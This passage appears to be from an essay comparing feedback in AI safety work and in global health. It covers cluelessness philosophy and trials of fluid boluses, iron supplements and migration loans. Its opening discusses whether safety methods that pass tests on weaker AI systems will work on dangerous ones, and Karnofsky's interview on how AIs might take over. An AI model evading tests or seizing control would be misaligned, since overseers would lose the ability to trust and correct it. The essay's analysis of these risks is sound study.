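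Suppose a safety method has a 50% chance of working on the first dangerous system, and methods that would work on it pass tests on weaker systems 95% of the time. If methods that would fail on it pass those tests only 30% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the method will work to 76%. If they pass 90% of the time, because the fatal problems appear only in very capable systems, a pass raises it only to 51%. Christiano's position is closer to the first case and Yudkowsky's to the second. Experiments on present systems can't fully settle who is right, because nobody can yet compare their results with those from a dangerous system.

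The speed of AI progress also affects whether people can correct mistakes. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that adapting to problems as they come up is usually the right approach, and that he would be tempted to work on something else if he thought people could do that with AI. Much of his case for planning ahead rests on the chance that AI systems could go from nearly human abilities to something far more powerful within months or a few years. When a new generation of systems arrives every few months, lessons from the last one may come too late to use. Karnofsky also thought speed could help, because a huge number of AI systems with roughly human ability might do thousands of years' worth of alignment research in a few months. People would have to trust the results, though, which brings back the problem of how to check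 them.

*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, traces the book's basic story to writing that appeared mostly between 2005 and 2008, before anyone could experiment on anything like today's models. The argument could still be right despite its age, and no experiment has shown that a fatal mistake would be survivable. But having no second try after a catastrophe doesn't determine how much people can learn before it, and the evidence on that has changed a good deal since 2008. A review in Lawfare treats what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three open questions on which the book's conclusion depends.

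### Acting without observations

In 2016, a reader of Kaufman's talk accepted that people working on AI risk could not observe the effects of their work and adjust, but replied that people can reach true beliefs by reasoning as well as by waiting to see what happens. The reader imagined donors locked in an underground room for life, who could give money away but never learn what it did. The reader argued that these donors would make their best guess and give, rather than declare themselves unable to choose.

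The critic added that every charity begins this way, citing the founders of the Against Malaria Foundation, who backed bed nets before seeing their own programme work. The critic was right that donors must sometimes choose without evidence, but this is a poor example. The foundation started in the mid-2000s, after the trials that Cochrane reviewed, so its founders could rely on other people's observations.

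The reply's other argument concerns the stakes. A driver on a remote road sees a man with a flat tyre and, further on, someone lying motionless. The driver knows how to change a tyre but has no medical training. The critic thinks it would be absurd to change the tyre just because the driver knows how, when a life may be at risk.

Most people would agree, but the driver in this story knows which outcome would be good and can learn a lot by walking over. The person may be asleep or need something simple. Walking over gets the driver feedback and is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Dragging an injured person into the car is different, because it could save them or damage their spine, and an untrained driver can't tell which just from knowing that a life is at stake.

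The same holds for expected values. Suppose a project will save some number of lives if it helps and cause the same number of deaths if it backfires. With a 51% chance of helping, a project with 1,000 lives at stake saves 20 on average, and one with a million at stake saves 20,000. With a 49% chance, the first causes 20 net deaths on average and the second causes 20,000. Raising the stakes makes the gain or loss larger but never turns a loss into a gain. Someone unsure whether a campaign has a 49% or a 51% chance of helping can't resolve the doubt by pointing out that humanity's survival is at stake.

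High stakes do make it valuable to find out whether a project would help. If a project is equally likely to save a million lives or cause a million deaths, going ahead without more information saves nobody on average. If a study had a 60% chance of correctly predicting which would happen, someone who went ahead only after a favourable result would do so half the time and save an average of 200,000 lives each time. The study would therefore be worth 100,000 lives on average. The critic came close to this point, and ended by suggesting that Kaufman's talk was really an argument for research into existential risk strategy. Kaufman wrote similarly in 2022 that filling the gaps in people's knowledge had been a strong candidate all along.

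Nobody can easily tell whether a strategist is right 60% of the time or 50%, because a strategist who concludes that a testing law will reduce the risk from AI may never find out whether that was correct. Reasoning can still rule out some bad plans, as the 2016 critic noted, and it can suggest which parts of a plan to test.

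## The view that feedback misses the effects that matter most

Kaufman and most of his critics agree that health workers can find out whether a programme helps. Karnofsky's remark that bed nets would be close to 50/50 if judged by their effects on all future generations suggests a reason to doubt this. Trials follow a few outcomes for a few years, and most of a programme's consequences may come later. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for having no adequate grounds to judge whether an action's total consequences, including remote ones, are good or bad. If health workers are clueless in this sense, their feedback covers only a small part of their effects, and they know no more about their total effect than people in AI safety know about theirs.

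### Remote effects that cancel out

Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes a simple form of the problem from a complex one. Her example of the simple form is a person who helps an old woman across a road, which delays them both, and then other people, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do then results partly from that help.

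These consequences almost certainly don't all cancel out. If there were 10,000 remote effects, each adding or subtracting one unit of good at random, the total would be zero on average, but in any one history it would typically be about 80 units above or below zero. With a million effects, the typical gap would be about 800. So stopping to help probably did more good or harm through its unforeseen effects than through the crossing itself, and nobody will ever know whether those effects were good or bad overall.

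Greaves thinks remote effects should not trouble anyone deciding whether to help a woman cross the road. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past would. The remote effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either choice, and the decision depends on the woman's safe crossing. Bed nets also have remote effects of this kind, but these effects are no reason to ignore a trial of the nets.

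The philosopher James Lenman objects that this depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when their evidence favours none of them. The rule can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a fifth if you list five colours. Greaves accepts that the rule fails in its general form, but points out that the usual way of drawing conclusions from medical trials relies on a similar assumption, so someone who rejected all such reasoning could not follow a doctor's advice either. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

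### What a bed net trial leaves out

People face complex cluelessness when they have specific reasons to think an action's remote effects will be much better than those of the alternative, other specific reasons to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Because the two sets of reasons are not symmetrical, people cannot assume they cancel out.

Greaves applies this to bed nets. Trials count deaths among young children, and charity evaluators convert a death prevented into perhaps 60 extra years of life. But a child who survives will probably have children, which makes the population larger, while parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen cites many studies in which the fall in births offsets the lives saved and several others in which it does so only partly. The studies'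 methods differ so much that it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

Even if demographers settled that question, nobody would know whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on wildlife and natural resources, but they also invent more. Philosophers disagree about whether an extra life worth living is good in itself.

Nets may also raise incomes, because children who avoid malaria may become more productive adults, although the evidence on growth conflicts too. Higher incomes bring their own dangers. Wiblin (2017), in *Making sense of long-term indirect effects*, gives the example of the Soviet Union, which industrialised extremely fast between the late 1920s and late 1940s. Millions left unproductive farm work, but the same growth helped Stalin get nuclear weapons soon after the United States did. Wiblin still thought that reducing poverty was probably good overall. Aid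 may also have political effects. Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when foreign donors pay for basic health services, governments provide less and citizens stop demanding more.

The effects on later generations could outweigh the lives saved because they may last so long. Suppose each life saved changes the size of every later generation by a tenth of a person. After ten generations the change adds up to one life, which equals the effect the trial measured. After a thousand generations it adds up to 100 lives, and we don't know whether they are lives gained or lost, or whether the change is good.

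Evaluators can measure more than they used to. GiveWell's 2012 analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation counted little except deaths among children under five, but its 2020 analysis also covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths, lost immunity and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. In a 2020 talk, Greaves praised this work but thought it did very little to solve the problem of unmeasured effects, since it left out almost all effects on population in later generations. Researchers can't fill this gap with a trial either, because they would have to wait a century to measure effects that far ahead.

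### Why a donor might have no preference

Mogensen extends the argument by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares equally about all consequences still need not prefer the malaria charity.

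Mogensen first claims that the evidence on remote effects is too poor to support a single set of probabilities, so a reasonable donor should keep many sets in mind, some more pessimistic about population growth than others. Philosophers call this having imprecise credences. He then adds a decision rule called maximality, under which the donor should prefer one charity only if it has the higher expected value on every set.

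A tiny increase in extinction risk is enough for one of the donor's sets of probabilities to favour Make-A-Wish. By an estimate of Bostrom's that Mogensen calls conservative, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A cut of one in 10^16 is therefore worth at least one life. If the donor's most pessimistic probabilities imply that each child saved raises the risk by more than that, then on those probabilities the nets do more harm than good.

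Mogensen admits that he can't prove that a reasonable donor's probabilities must be so spread out. Maximality also has the awkward consequence of letting people turn down a certain gain. For example, one bet might pay $15 if an event happens and cost $10 if it doesn't, while a second bet has the same terms against the event. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but if the event's probability is vague enough, maximality lets people turn down each bet. Mogensen thinks the alternative rules have serious faults too. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but can't find a theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

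A more traditional answer is that the donor should make a best guess at every probability and act on the result. Greaves is uneasy about this because the guesses would be so arbitrary. One donor might guess that population growth is good and spend 20% of their salary on increasing it. Another might guess the opposite and spend 20% on reducing it, and between them they would achieve nothing.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

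Greaves and Mogensen discuss effects that people can name. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that many of the futures that matter have not occurred to anyone. Someone judging the steam engine in 1780 could have worried about accidents and lost jobs, but not about global warming, because nobody yet knew that burning coal could warm the climate. A person can't assign a probability to a possibility they have never thought of. He also doubts that intuitions about which strategy is better account for such possibilities accurately enough. He concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences can't say which strategy is better overall.

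His argument applies to bed nets, carbon taxes and AI safety alike. In June 2026 DiGiovanni (2026) restated it in *Cluelessness* and asked for criticism, and the Effective Altruism Forum published several replies from a competition. He thinks that to prefer one action to another, a person must have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it. One reply, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that people could have indirect evidence of what this idealised version would prefer. That is true in principle, and it would help every cause, but somebody would still have to find the evidence.

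### How much feedback can correct

Suppose the officials in the invented district trace the extra deaths to the nets and go back to spraying. If they are clueless about the total effect of saving a child's life, they are also clueless about whether the correction made the world better overall. Most people would find that conclusion absurd, which is a good reason to suspect that the argument contains a mistake.

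Still, if the argument is right, feedback can improve a programme's measured effects without showing whether the programme saves lives overall. Suppose the district's health programme loses 5,000 lives in total on the gloomiest probabilities the officials consider reasonable, and saves 8,000 on the most hopeful. A correction that saves another 160 children changes the range to between 4,840 lives lost and 8,160 saved, ignoring any remote effects of those children's own lives. The officials still can't tell whether the total is positive or negative. If the remote effects cancelled in expectation, as they do in simple cluelessness, the 160 lives would settle that question.

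So the second premise of the argument based on Kaufman's talk, that evidence of harm in health work usually arrives in time, could hold for child deaths but not for the total effect. Mogensen does not think this favours AI safety. He expects efforts to reduce extinction risk, including the risk from AI, to face the same objection, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their aims.

Feedback captures slightly more of the long-term effects in climate work than in health work, since some of the carbon dioxide people emit today will stay in the air for many centuries. Officials who measure a cut in emissions therefore learn something about the distant future as well as this year. But a carbon tax also changes growth and politics, and emissions inventories don't measure how those changes affect later generations.

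### Why remote effects may count for less

The argument is much weaker if remote effects fade. In the earlier example, each life saved changed every later generation by a tenth of a person. If that change instead halves with each generation, the total never exceeds a fifth of a life, and the trial has measured most of the effect.

Greaves denies that the effects fade in the case of the old woman at the crossing, because the number of people whose identity depends on that moment keeps growing. But a change in who is born need not make the world much better or worse. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad looks for evidence in persistence studies, in which economists search for lasting effects of historical events. Studies of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged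 areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Economists have found some longer-lasting effects, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa that suffered most from the slave trade, but Thorstad considers them rare and many of them disputed.

These studies are better evidence about local prosperity than about humanity's future. If a war affected all of Japan equally, comparing its cities would not reveal the effect. Such a comparison also could not detect a tiny change in the risk of extinction, and Mogensen's argument depends mostly on changes of that kind.

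Thorstad also argues that an effect can last and still hardly matter to a decision. People who know nothing about an action's long-run value should start by treating gains and losses as equally likely, so that the expected value is zero. A forecast should then move them only as far as it deserves. In one model he discusses, they multiply the forecast by

D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance),

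where the noise variance measures how far forecasts tend to miss, and the prior variance measures how widely long-run values spread in the first place. Suppose that nets save 100 children and a forecaster predicts that the survivors' effects on later generations will cost 400 lives. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, D is 0.1, and the expected remote loss is only 40 lives. The nets are still worth giving out.

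There is good reason to think the noise is large. Thorstad found only a few studies of how well people forecast even 20 or 30 years ahead, and their results were mixed. Most experts refuse to forecast over centuries. But Greaves would dispute the starting point, because she thinks inconclusive arguments on both sides don't oblige anyone to treat gains and losses as equally likely. Thorstad grants in a note that perfect symmetry may be wrong in cases of complex cluelessness, though he thinks that with rough symmetry, a good deal of the gains and losses would still cancel out.

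Thorstad's last reason concerns options that people don't know they have. Treating 17 particular children for blindness on exactly the right days might transform the long-term future, but donors choosing between real charities can't take that option because they couldn't identify the children. Thorstad concludes that far-future effects should dominate many fewer decisions than longtermists think.

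All this helps the case for health work much more than the case for AI safety. If remote effects fade or mostly cancel, a trial of bed nets measures most of the effects that matter. An AI safety campaign would risk less far-future harm but also offer less far-future benefit, and nobody can measure its near-term effect on AI risk. Thorstad adds that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry more careful, and may turn out to have funded a developer of dangerous systems.

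### Giving near effects extra weight

A donor could also refuse to count all consequences equally. Greaves rejects the suggestion that people should ignore whatever they cannot estimate, though she finds it tempting. She compares it to looking under a lamppost because that is where the light is. If you knew that pressing a button would set off a nuclear explosion in 2,000 years and kill millions of people, you would have an overwhelming reason not to press it.

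Economists often give later events less weight just because they are later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a million deaths in 2,000 years would count for less than one four-hundredth of a death today, so pressing the button would hardly matter. Most philosophers reject this kind of discounting. A donor could avoid this result by fully counting distant deaths that are foreseeable and ignoring only effects that nobody can identify as good or bad. However, that is close to the lamppost rule.

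Giving extra weight to identifiable people has a different problem, which is that it favours Make-A-Wish over bed nets, whereas a preference for near effects favours the nets. In 2013 Make-A-Wish arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The donors knew whom they had helped. Nobody can name the children saved by bed nets, because a trial shows only that fewer children died.

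Other people think it is neither good nor bad to bring new people into existence. This view removes much of the puzzle about how bed nets affect population, though a larger population could still help or harm people who would have existed anyway. It also weakens the far-future case for preventing extinction, so the case for AI safety rests mainly on protecting people alive today, and a campaigner still has no evidence on whether a testing law does that. An ethic that favours near effects therefore restores the advantage of health work, because people can measure many of those effects there.

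*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another reply from the 2026 competition, accepts that cluelessness is a serious problem but advises people to start with the reasons for and against a particular action rather than its effect on global welfare. People in both causes could follow this advice, but a health official's reasons would include a measured fall in deaths, while an AI campaigner's would mostly be arguments.

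Greaves herself doubts how deep the problem goes. People choose careers and decide whether to have children, and governments raise taxes, with serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most still reach a decision by using their judgement. If that is sensible, donors can do the same. This reasoning supports acting on AI safety as much as on health, but it gives neither field new information about whether its judgement was right.

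### Aiming at a single variable

Greaves's favourite response is to choose work meant to improve the far future, such as reducing the chance of human extinction. Someone who does this needs to know whether the work makes extinction less likely and whether it is good for humanity to survive, but does not have to predict population, incomes and politics for a thousand generations.

Asteroid detection is probably the best case for this approach. Since the 1990s, the projects known as the Spaceguard Survey have mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead and estimate how often large objects hit the Earth, and the benefits of avoiding extinction could last a very long time. Thorstad accepts that far-future benefits may well have outweighed nearer ones in the decision to fund the survey.

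His cost estimate is less secure than the astronomy. He calculates a cost of about $7 for each expected life saved, assuming that 10^13 people will live in the future, the lowest figure he considers. That is correct if the chance that an undetected asteroid will hit in the next century and kill everyone is one in a million. But he gives one in a million as the chance of extinction once such an asteroid has hit, and says that one hits every 6,000 centuries. Multiplying the two probabilities raises the cost to about $42,000 a life, well above the cost of saving a life with nets. Much higher estimates of the number of future people would make the survey cheap again.

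Focusing on extinction risk helps AI safety work more than health work, because a bed net programme has no clear effect on that risk. But this focus is only useful to people who can tell whether they are raising or lowering the risk. Astronomers know that finding an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit Earth, although research on deflecting asteroids could create new dangers. By contrast, an AI testing law might make developers more careful, or it might start a dispute that stops a stricter law from passing.

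A reader of Greaves's talk made a similar complaint. Greaves had opened the talk with PlayPumps, roundabouts that pumped water when children played on them and turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. The reader often could not tell longtermist projects from PlayPumps, and pointed out that someone had at least measured how well the pumps worked.

Wiblin suggested looking for signposts, which are things people can measure now that reliably point towards a good future. He compared them to controlling the board in chess, which helps a player choose a move without working out the whole game. His list included peace, better moral attitudes and ways to align AI with human interests. Chess players trust their signposts because they have seen how millions of games ended, but nobody has seen how a civilisation fares after building machines more intelligent than itself.

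## What trials have found in health programmes, and what funders did next

The argument built on Kaufman's talk includes the claims that evidence of harm in health work usually arrives while somebody can still stop a programme, and that the people in charge then stop it. Neither claim covers the remote effects that no trial measures. Apart from those effects, anyone can check both claims, because researchers have run large trials of several accepted treatments and programmes, and the decisions that followed are on record.

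### Rapid fluids for children in shock

When a severe infection puts a child into shock, too little blood reaches the organs. The hands and feet turn cold and the pulse becomes weak and fast. Doctors have long responded with a bolus, a large dose of fluid run quickly into a vein. The evidence for this seemingly obvious treatment was mostly expert opinion that drew on two sets of cases from a single specialist hospital, according to *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* (Kiguli, Akech and colleagues, 2014). Training courses endorsed by the World Health Organization (WHO) were nevertheless spreading the practice to hospitals in poorer countries.

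*Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (Maitland, Kiguli and colleagues, 2011) reported the first randomised trial to compare a bolus with no bolus. The trial, FEAST, took place in six hospitals without intensive care in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Its main part enrolled 3,141 children with a fever and signs of poor circulation. One group received a bolus of salt solution, another a bolus containing albumin (a blood protein), and a third no bolus. All the children got the usual drugs for their infections and a slow drip.

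Within 48 hours, 10.5% of the children in the salt group and 10.6% of those in the albumin group had died, compared with 7.3% of those who got no bolus. Of the 2,097 children who received a bolus, 221 died. About 153 would have died at the rate seen in the children who got none.

A doctor on one of these wards could hardly have noticed the harm, because the boluses killed roughly one extra child for every 30 treated, and many of these children would have died anyway. What doctors could see was also misleading, because recovery from shock, a proxy for survival, improved while survival got worse. Kiguli and colleagues describe a later analysis in which children who got a bolus recovered from shock better than the others, but were more likely to die when their heart and circulation failed.

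An independent committee checked the trial's results as they came in and recommended that the researchers stop enrolling children when enrolment was 459 short of the 3,600 target. Correction was quick inside the trial but took much longer outside it.

Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, changed its guideline in March 2012, ten months after the FEAST results came out. WHO was revising its handbook for children's hospitals at the time, and the FEAST researchers sent it extra unpublished data. In March 2013, participants in a Kenyan meeting of children's doctors, with representatives from ten African countries, wrote to WHO asking for a change. The new handbook, published that May, still told staff to give a child in shock 20 ml of fluid per kilogram as fast as possible, and up to 60 ml per kilogram if the shock persisted. Most children in FEAST had received a single dose of 20 ml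 per kilogram over an hour, so WHO was recommending a more aggressive treatment than the one that had raised deaths.

WHO had in fact started a separate review two months earlier, at a meeting that Maitland attended. That review led to WHO's *Paediatric emergency triage, assessment and treatment* (2016), published about five years after the trial. Under this guideline, staff in poorly equipped hospitals should not give rapid fluids to children who have only one or two of the three signs of poor circulation: cold hands and feet, a slow return of colour after someone presses the skin, and a weak, fast pulse. Children with all three should still get fluids, but in smaller amounts and more slowly, at 10 to 20 ml per kilogram over 30 to 60 minutes.

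Researchers still dispute whether that exception is a mistake. Only 65 children in FEAST had all three signs. Of the 50 who received a bolus, 24 died (48%), compared with 3 of the 15 who did not (20%). If boluses made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time. WHO's experts thought the group was too small for reasonable certainty. Houston, George and Maitland (2018), in *Implications for paediatric shock management in resource-limited settings*, reply that the harm in this group matches the harm in the whole trial, which is better evidence than 65 children alone. They also expect some children outside WHO's definition to get a bolus, because staff disagree about how fast colour returns to the skin.

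FEAST has limits too. *Fluid Bolus Therapy in Pediatric Sepsis* repeats the criticism that most of the children did not meet WHO's definition of shock, and that the hospitals lacked the intensive care that richer ones use to manage the side effects of fluids. This may partly explain why doctors elsewhere have changed so little. In 2025 George and Maitland wrote in *Fluid Resuscitation in Pediatric Cerebral Malaria* that boluses were still the standard emergency treatment for shock worldwide. A later trial in adults gives those doctors some reason to worry. According to *Fluids in sepsis*, 48.1% of patients died under a protocol that called for aggressive fluid treatment, compared with 33% under usual care. The protocol also included blood transfusions and drugs to raise blood pressure, so the fluids may not have caused all the extra deaths.

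Nobody knows how many deaths WHO's delay caused. Kiguli and colleagues estimate that if a million children met FEAST's broad definition of shock and all received a bolus, about 33,000 more would die than if none did. If African hospitals gave boluses to 100,000 such children a year, there would be about 16,500 extra deaths over five years. WHO could not have prevented all of these by acting at once, since many hospitals are slow to follow new guidelines. But even a fairly small share of them would far exceed the 68 or so extra deaths in the trial that revealed the problem.

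### Iron supplements on Pemba

WHO once recommended iron supplements for all young children in countries where more than 40% of people in at-risk groups had anaemia, but few governments followed this advice. *Dietary strategies for improving iron status* explains that two very large trials, in Nepal and on the Tanzanian island of Pemba, were meant to provide stronger evidence of benefit that advocates could use to persuade governments.

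*Effects of routine prophylactic supplementation with iron and folic acid* (Sazawal, Black and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial in children aged one month to almost three years on Pemba, where malaria was intense. The researchers gave daily iron and folic acid (a B vitamin) to 7,950 children, the same with zinc to 8,120, and a placebo to 8,006. They stopped giving iron early because the trial's safety board saw more deaths and hospital admissions among the children who received it. *Influence of host iron status on Plasmodium falciparum infection*, a review of this research, reports that children on iron were 12% more likely to die or need hospital treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 23%.

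The parallel trial took place in a part of Nepal without malaria, where the supplements had no effect on deaths. Researchers concluded that iron had done harm on Pemba by making malaria worse. Pemba and Nepal differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than either trial. But the conclusion fits with other findings. *Universal iron supplementation* cites a six-month study in which children short of iron had about 30% less malaria than those with enough.

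After expert consultations, WHO and UNICEF urged caution and advised health workers to target iron at children with anaemia who were likely to be iron-deficient. *Approaches for Reducing the Risk of Early-Life Iron Deficiency-Induced Brain Dysfunction* credits the trial with changing how health services gave iron to tens of millions of children. Most of these children had not yet been harmed, because so few governments had followed the original advice.

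A health service that reacted to the Pemba trial's main result by withholding iron from everybody would have harmed children who were anaemic or short of iron. *Effect of routine prophylactic supplementation with iron and folic acid* (2006), the paper on the Nepal trial, points out that iron relieves severe anaemia and helps brain development in children who are short of it. A smaller study within the Pemba trial, in which children had quicker access to malaria treatment, suggested that iron reduced serious illness in those who were anaemic or short of iron.

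Testing every child first was impractical. According to *Co-trimoxazole or multivitamin multimineral supplement for post-discharge outcomes after severe anaemia*, the tests place a heavy burden on health services and become unreliable when a child has a fever. It was also unclear whether the tests would identify the right children. Veenemans and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Supplementation with Zinc and Other Micronutrients on Malaria*, reported a much smaller trial in mainland Tanzania that contradicted the Pemba study. Supplements containing iron and other nutrients increased malaria episodes by 41% in iron-deficient children. Veenemans and colleagues suspected that the blood test in the Pemba study had misclassified some children with inflammation or a hidden malaria infection as iron-deficient.

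In 2011 WHO changed its advice again. Health services in malarial areas could give iron if they also worked to prevent, diagnose and treat malaria. A trial in Ghana supported this, and a Cochrane review found no overall harm when children also had bed nets and malaria treatment. *Universal iron supplementation* cites a more recent Cochrane review of 35 trials and also reports no extra risk where malaria care is good.

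*Iron, anemia and hepcidin in malaria* cautions that many of the later, reassuring trials were smaller than Pemba's, and that many gave children nets or preventive drugs that could have hidden any harm from iron. This is a serious concern mainly where the iron arrives but the malaria drugs run out, since a ministry that reliably supplies nets and drugs with the iron gives children the same protection as those in the trials. The original finding has therefore survived in a narrower form, and WHO took about five years after Sazawal's paper to turn it into advice that a clinic could follow without testing everyone.

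### How small a harm a trial can find

The Pemba trial included more than 24,000 children, but that was too few to settle from deaths alone whether iron was harmful. Deaths were 15% higher among the children who got iron, but if iron had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 19% of the time. The researchers got a clearer answer by also counting hospital admissions, which are much more common than deaths.

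A standard formula shows why trials have this trouble. Suppose researchers assign children individually to two equal groups, in which the true death rates are p₁ and p₂. They use the usual 5% threshold, which means that if there is no real difference they will wrongly report one 5% of the time, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of children they need in each group is roughly

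n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the two values that correspond to the 5% threshold and the 80% chance.

For a difference like the one in FEAST, 7.3% against 10.5%, the sum in the square brackets is 0.162 and the squared difference is 0.00102, so the trial needs about 1,240 children per group. If a programme instead raises the yearly death rate among young children from 1.0% to 1.1%, the sum falls to 0.0208 and the squared difference to 0.000001, so the trial needs about 163,000 children per group, or 326,000 in all. The difference between the groups is 32 times smaller than in FEAST, and because the formula squares it, this alone would make the trial about 1,000 times larger. But deaths are also rarer, so the results vary less, and the trial is only about 130 times larger.

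Few researchers could run a trial that big. With a more realistic 10,000 children per group, they would expect 100 deaths in the control group and 110 in the programme group, and would have only about a 10% chance of a statistically significant result. If a government gave the programme to 10 million children, it would cause 10,000 extra deaths a year. Harms of this size are usually discovered after rollout, if at all.

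A trial that randomly assigns whole villages, as in the hypothetical bed net district, needs more children than one that assigns each child separately. With 200 young children in each village and a correlation of only 0.002 between deaths in the same village, it needs 40% more, which brings the total to about 228,000 per group.

FEAST detected harm partly because its patients were so ill. When 7% of children die within two days under the safer treatment, a trial of a few thousand children can show that another treatment is worse. Harm is harder to detect this way in programmes for mostly healthy children, such as vaccination or supplements, even though they reach far more people. A trial can rule out disastrous harm from such a programme, but it will often miss a harm that is small for each child and large across a country.

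### A loan programme that stopped working

Poor farm workers in Bangladesh often run short of money and food in months with little work. Through a programme called No Lean Season, the charity Evidence Action and a local partner offered their households small interest-free loans so that somebody could travel to find a temporary job. Two randomised trials, in 2008 and 2014, found that such offers increased migration, income and spending. A third, in 2013, found no increase in migration, perhaps because political violence made travel dangerous that year. GiveWell weighed these results and named No Lean Season one of its top charities in November 2017, estimating that it did about five times as much good per dollar as handing out cash.

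The programme offered loans to 16,268 households in 2016 and to 158,155 in 2017. Evidence Action and outside researchers ran another randomised trial during the 2017 season to test whether the results of small trials would hold at this scale. Evidence Action began discussing the first findings with GiveWell the following July.

GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that the trial found no evidence that the loans raised or lowered migration, and no significant effect on income or spending. If the result is right, the programme wasted money that year but did not backfire.

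The researchers favoured the explanation that the loans went to the wrong people. Staff had targets for the number of loans, and the households easiest to sign up were those planning to travel anyway. Mushfiq Mobarak, one of the economists behind the trials, suggested to WJCT (2019), a radio station in Florida, that staff stopped offering loans once they had met targets that were too low. Severe floods may also have disrupted the season. Or the programme may not work at scale, for instance because the extra migrants compete with their neighbours for jobs. The trial showed that migration had not increased, but the researchers could not tell from it which of these explanations were right.

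GiveWell still counted the earlier trials when it changed its estimate. It had expected the programme to produce 80% of the extra migration seen in the most successful version of the 2014 trial. It lowered that to 40%, which halved the good it expected from each dollar. In 2018, GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed that No Lean Season should leave the list, and Evidence Action stopped asking for money for it.

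No Lean Season still had more than two years of funding, so Evidence Action kept it open, revised its instructions to staff, ran the loans again in the 2018 season and started another large trial. The programme ended because of a separate dispute with its local partner. In February 2019, Evidence Action's staff reported that the partner had told them its government licences were improper and that an official had asked for a bribe to fix them. Evidence Action ended the partnership and hired a law firm to investigate, but the partner largely refused to cooperate, and many of the facts remain unclear.

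GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, from June 2019, explains that losing the partner "tipped the balance". Finding a new one would have cost too much for a programme whose prospects already looked weaker. Researchers were still collecting data for the second large trial, so Evidence Action decided to close the programme without knowing whether the new instructions had worked. It might well have looked for another partner if the earlier trial had not been disappointing, and it would probably have waited for the next results if there had been no dispute. GiveWell later moved its remaining money to a deworming programme.

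No Lean Season may also have contributed to deaths, a harm that migration and income figures could not measure. In January 2019 a truck hit a shed at a brick kiln in Bangladesh and killed 13 people who were sleeping inside. Five of them came from households that had received money from the programme, and four of those five were aged 15 to 17, although the programme's rules required migrants to be adults. Whether the programme contributed to their deaths depends on whether they would have travelled without it. If the 2018 loans were like those of 2017, which apparently did not increase migration, the five would probably have gone anyway. But Evidence Action had changed the programme to persuade more people to go. GiveWell saw no good reason to think that the programme raised the risk of such accidents in general.

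This case offers limited reassurance because it was unusual. Evidence Action tested its own programme at full scale and published the result, which led to the programme's removal from GiveWell's influential list of top charities. GiveWell, which had by then dealt with hundreds of organisations, wrote that very few had done anything similar. From 2011 until that decision, it had removed only one other top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation in 2013, because it doubted the foundation could use more money well in the near term. So in about seven years, one charity lost its place because of a disappointing trial. Perhaps GiveWell chose the others well, but the low number could also reflect how few charities run such trials.

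### How often results change practice

No Lean Season had an unusually attentive funder. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a broader view. It examined 3,017 trials of medical practices in leading journals for "medical reversals", in which a trial found that a practice doctors were already using was no better than what came before it or than doing less. It found 396, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested existing practices.

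Researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, so the survey does not show that a quarter of medicine is useless. A reversed practice may also be expensive and no better than the alternative without being harmful. Only 30 of the 396 studies took place in low- or middle-income countries, where most global health programmes operate, so the survey is weak evidence of how many of those programmes would fail a similar test.

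Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not count how many doctors changed their practice. Citing earlier research, they write that doctors give up established practices slowly and with resistance. Regulators can sometimes force a change. The American drug regulator approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 under a fast procedure, then withdrew approval in November 2011 after evidence showed that the drug did not help patients live longer. But no regulator can withdraw approval for a habit such as giving rapid fluids, and WHO can only advise.

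DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, measured more directly what happens after a trial. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with a team of behavioural scientists. Most tested a letter or an email meant to change what people did, such as a simpler notice asking them to pay a fine. The results were easy to use because the cities had helped design the messages, the legal and political checks were already complete, and the changes cost little. The researchers later asked every department involved whether it was using the new message.

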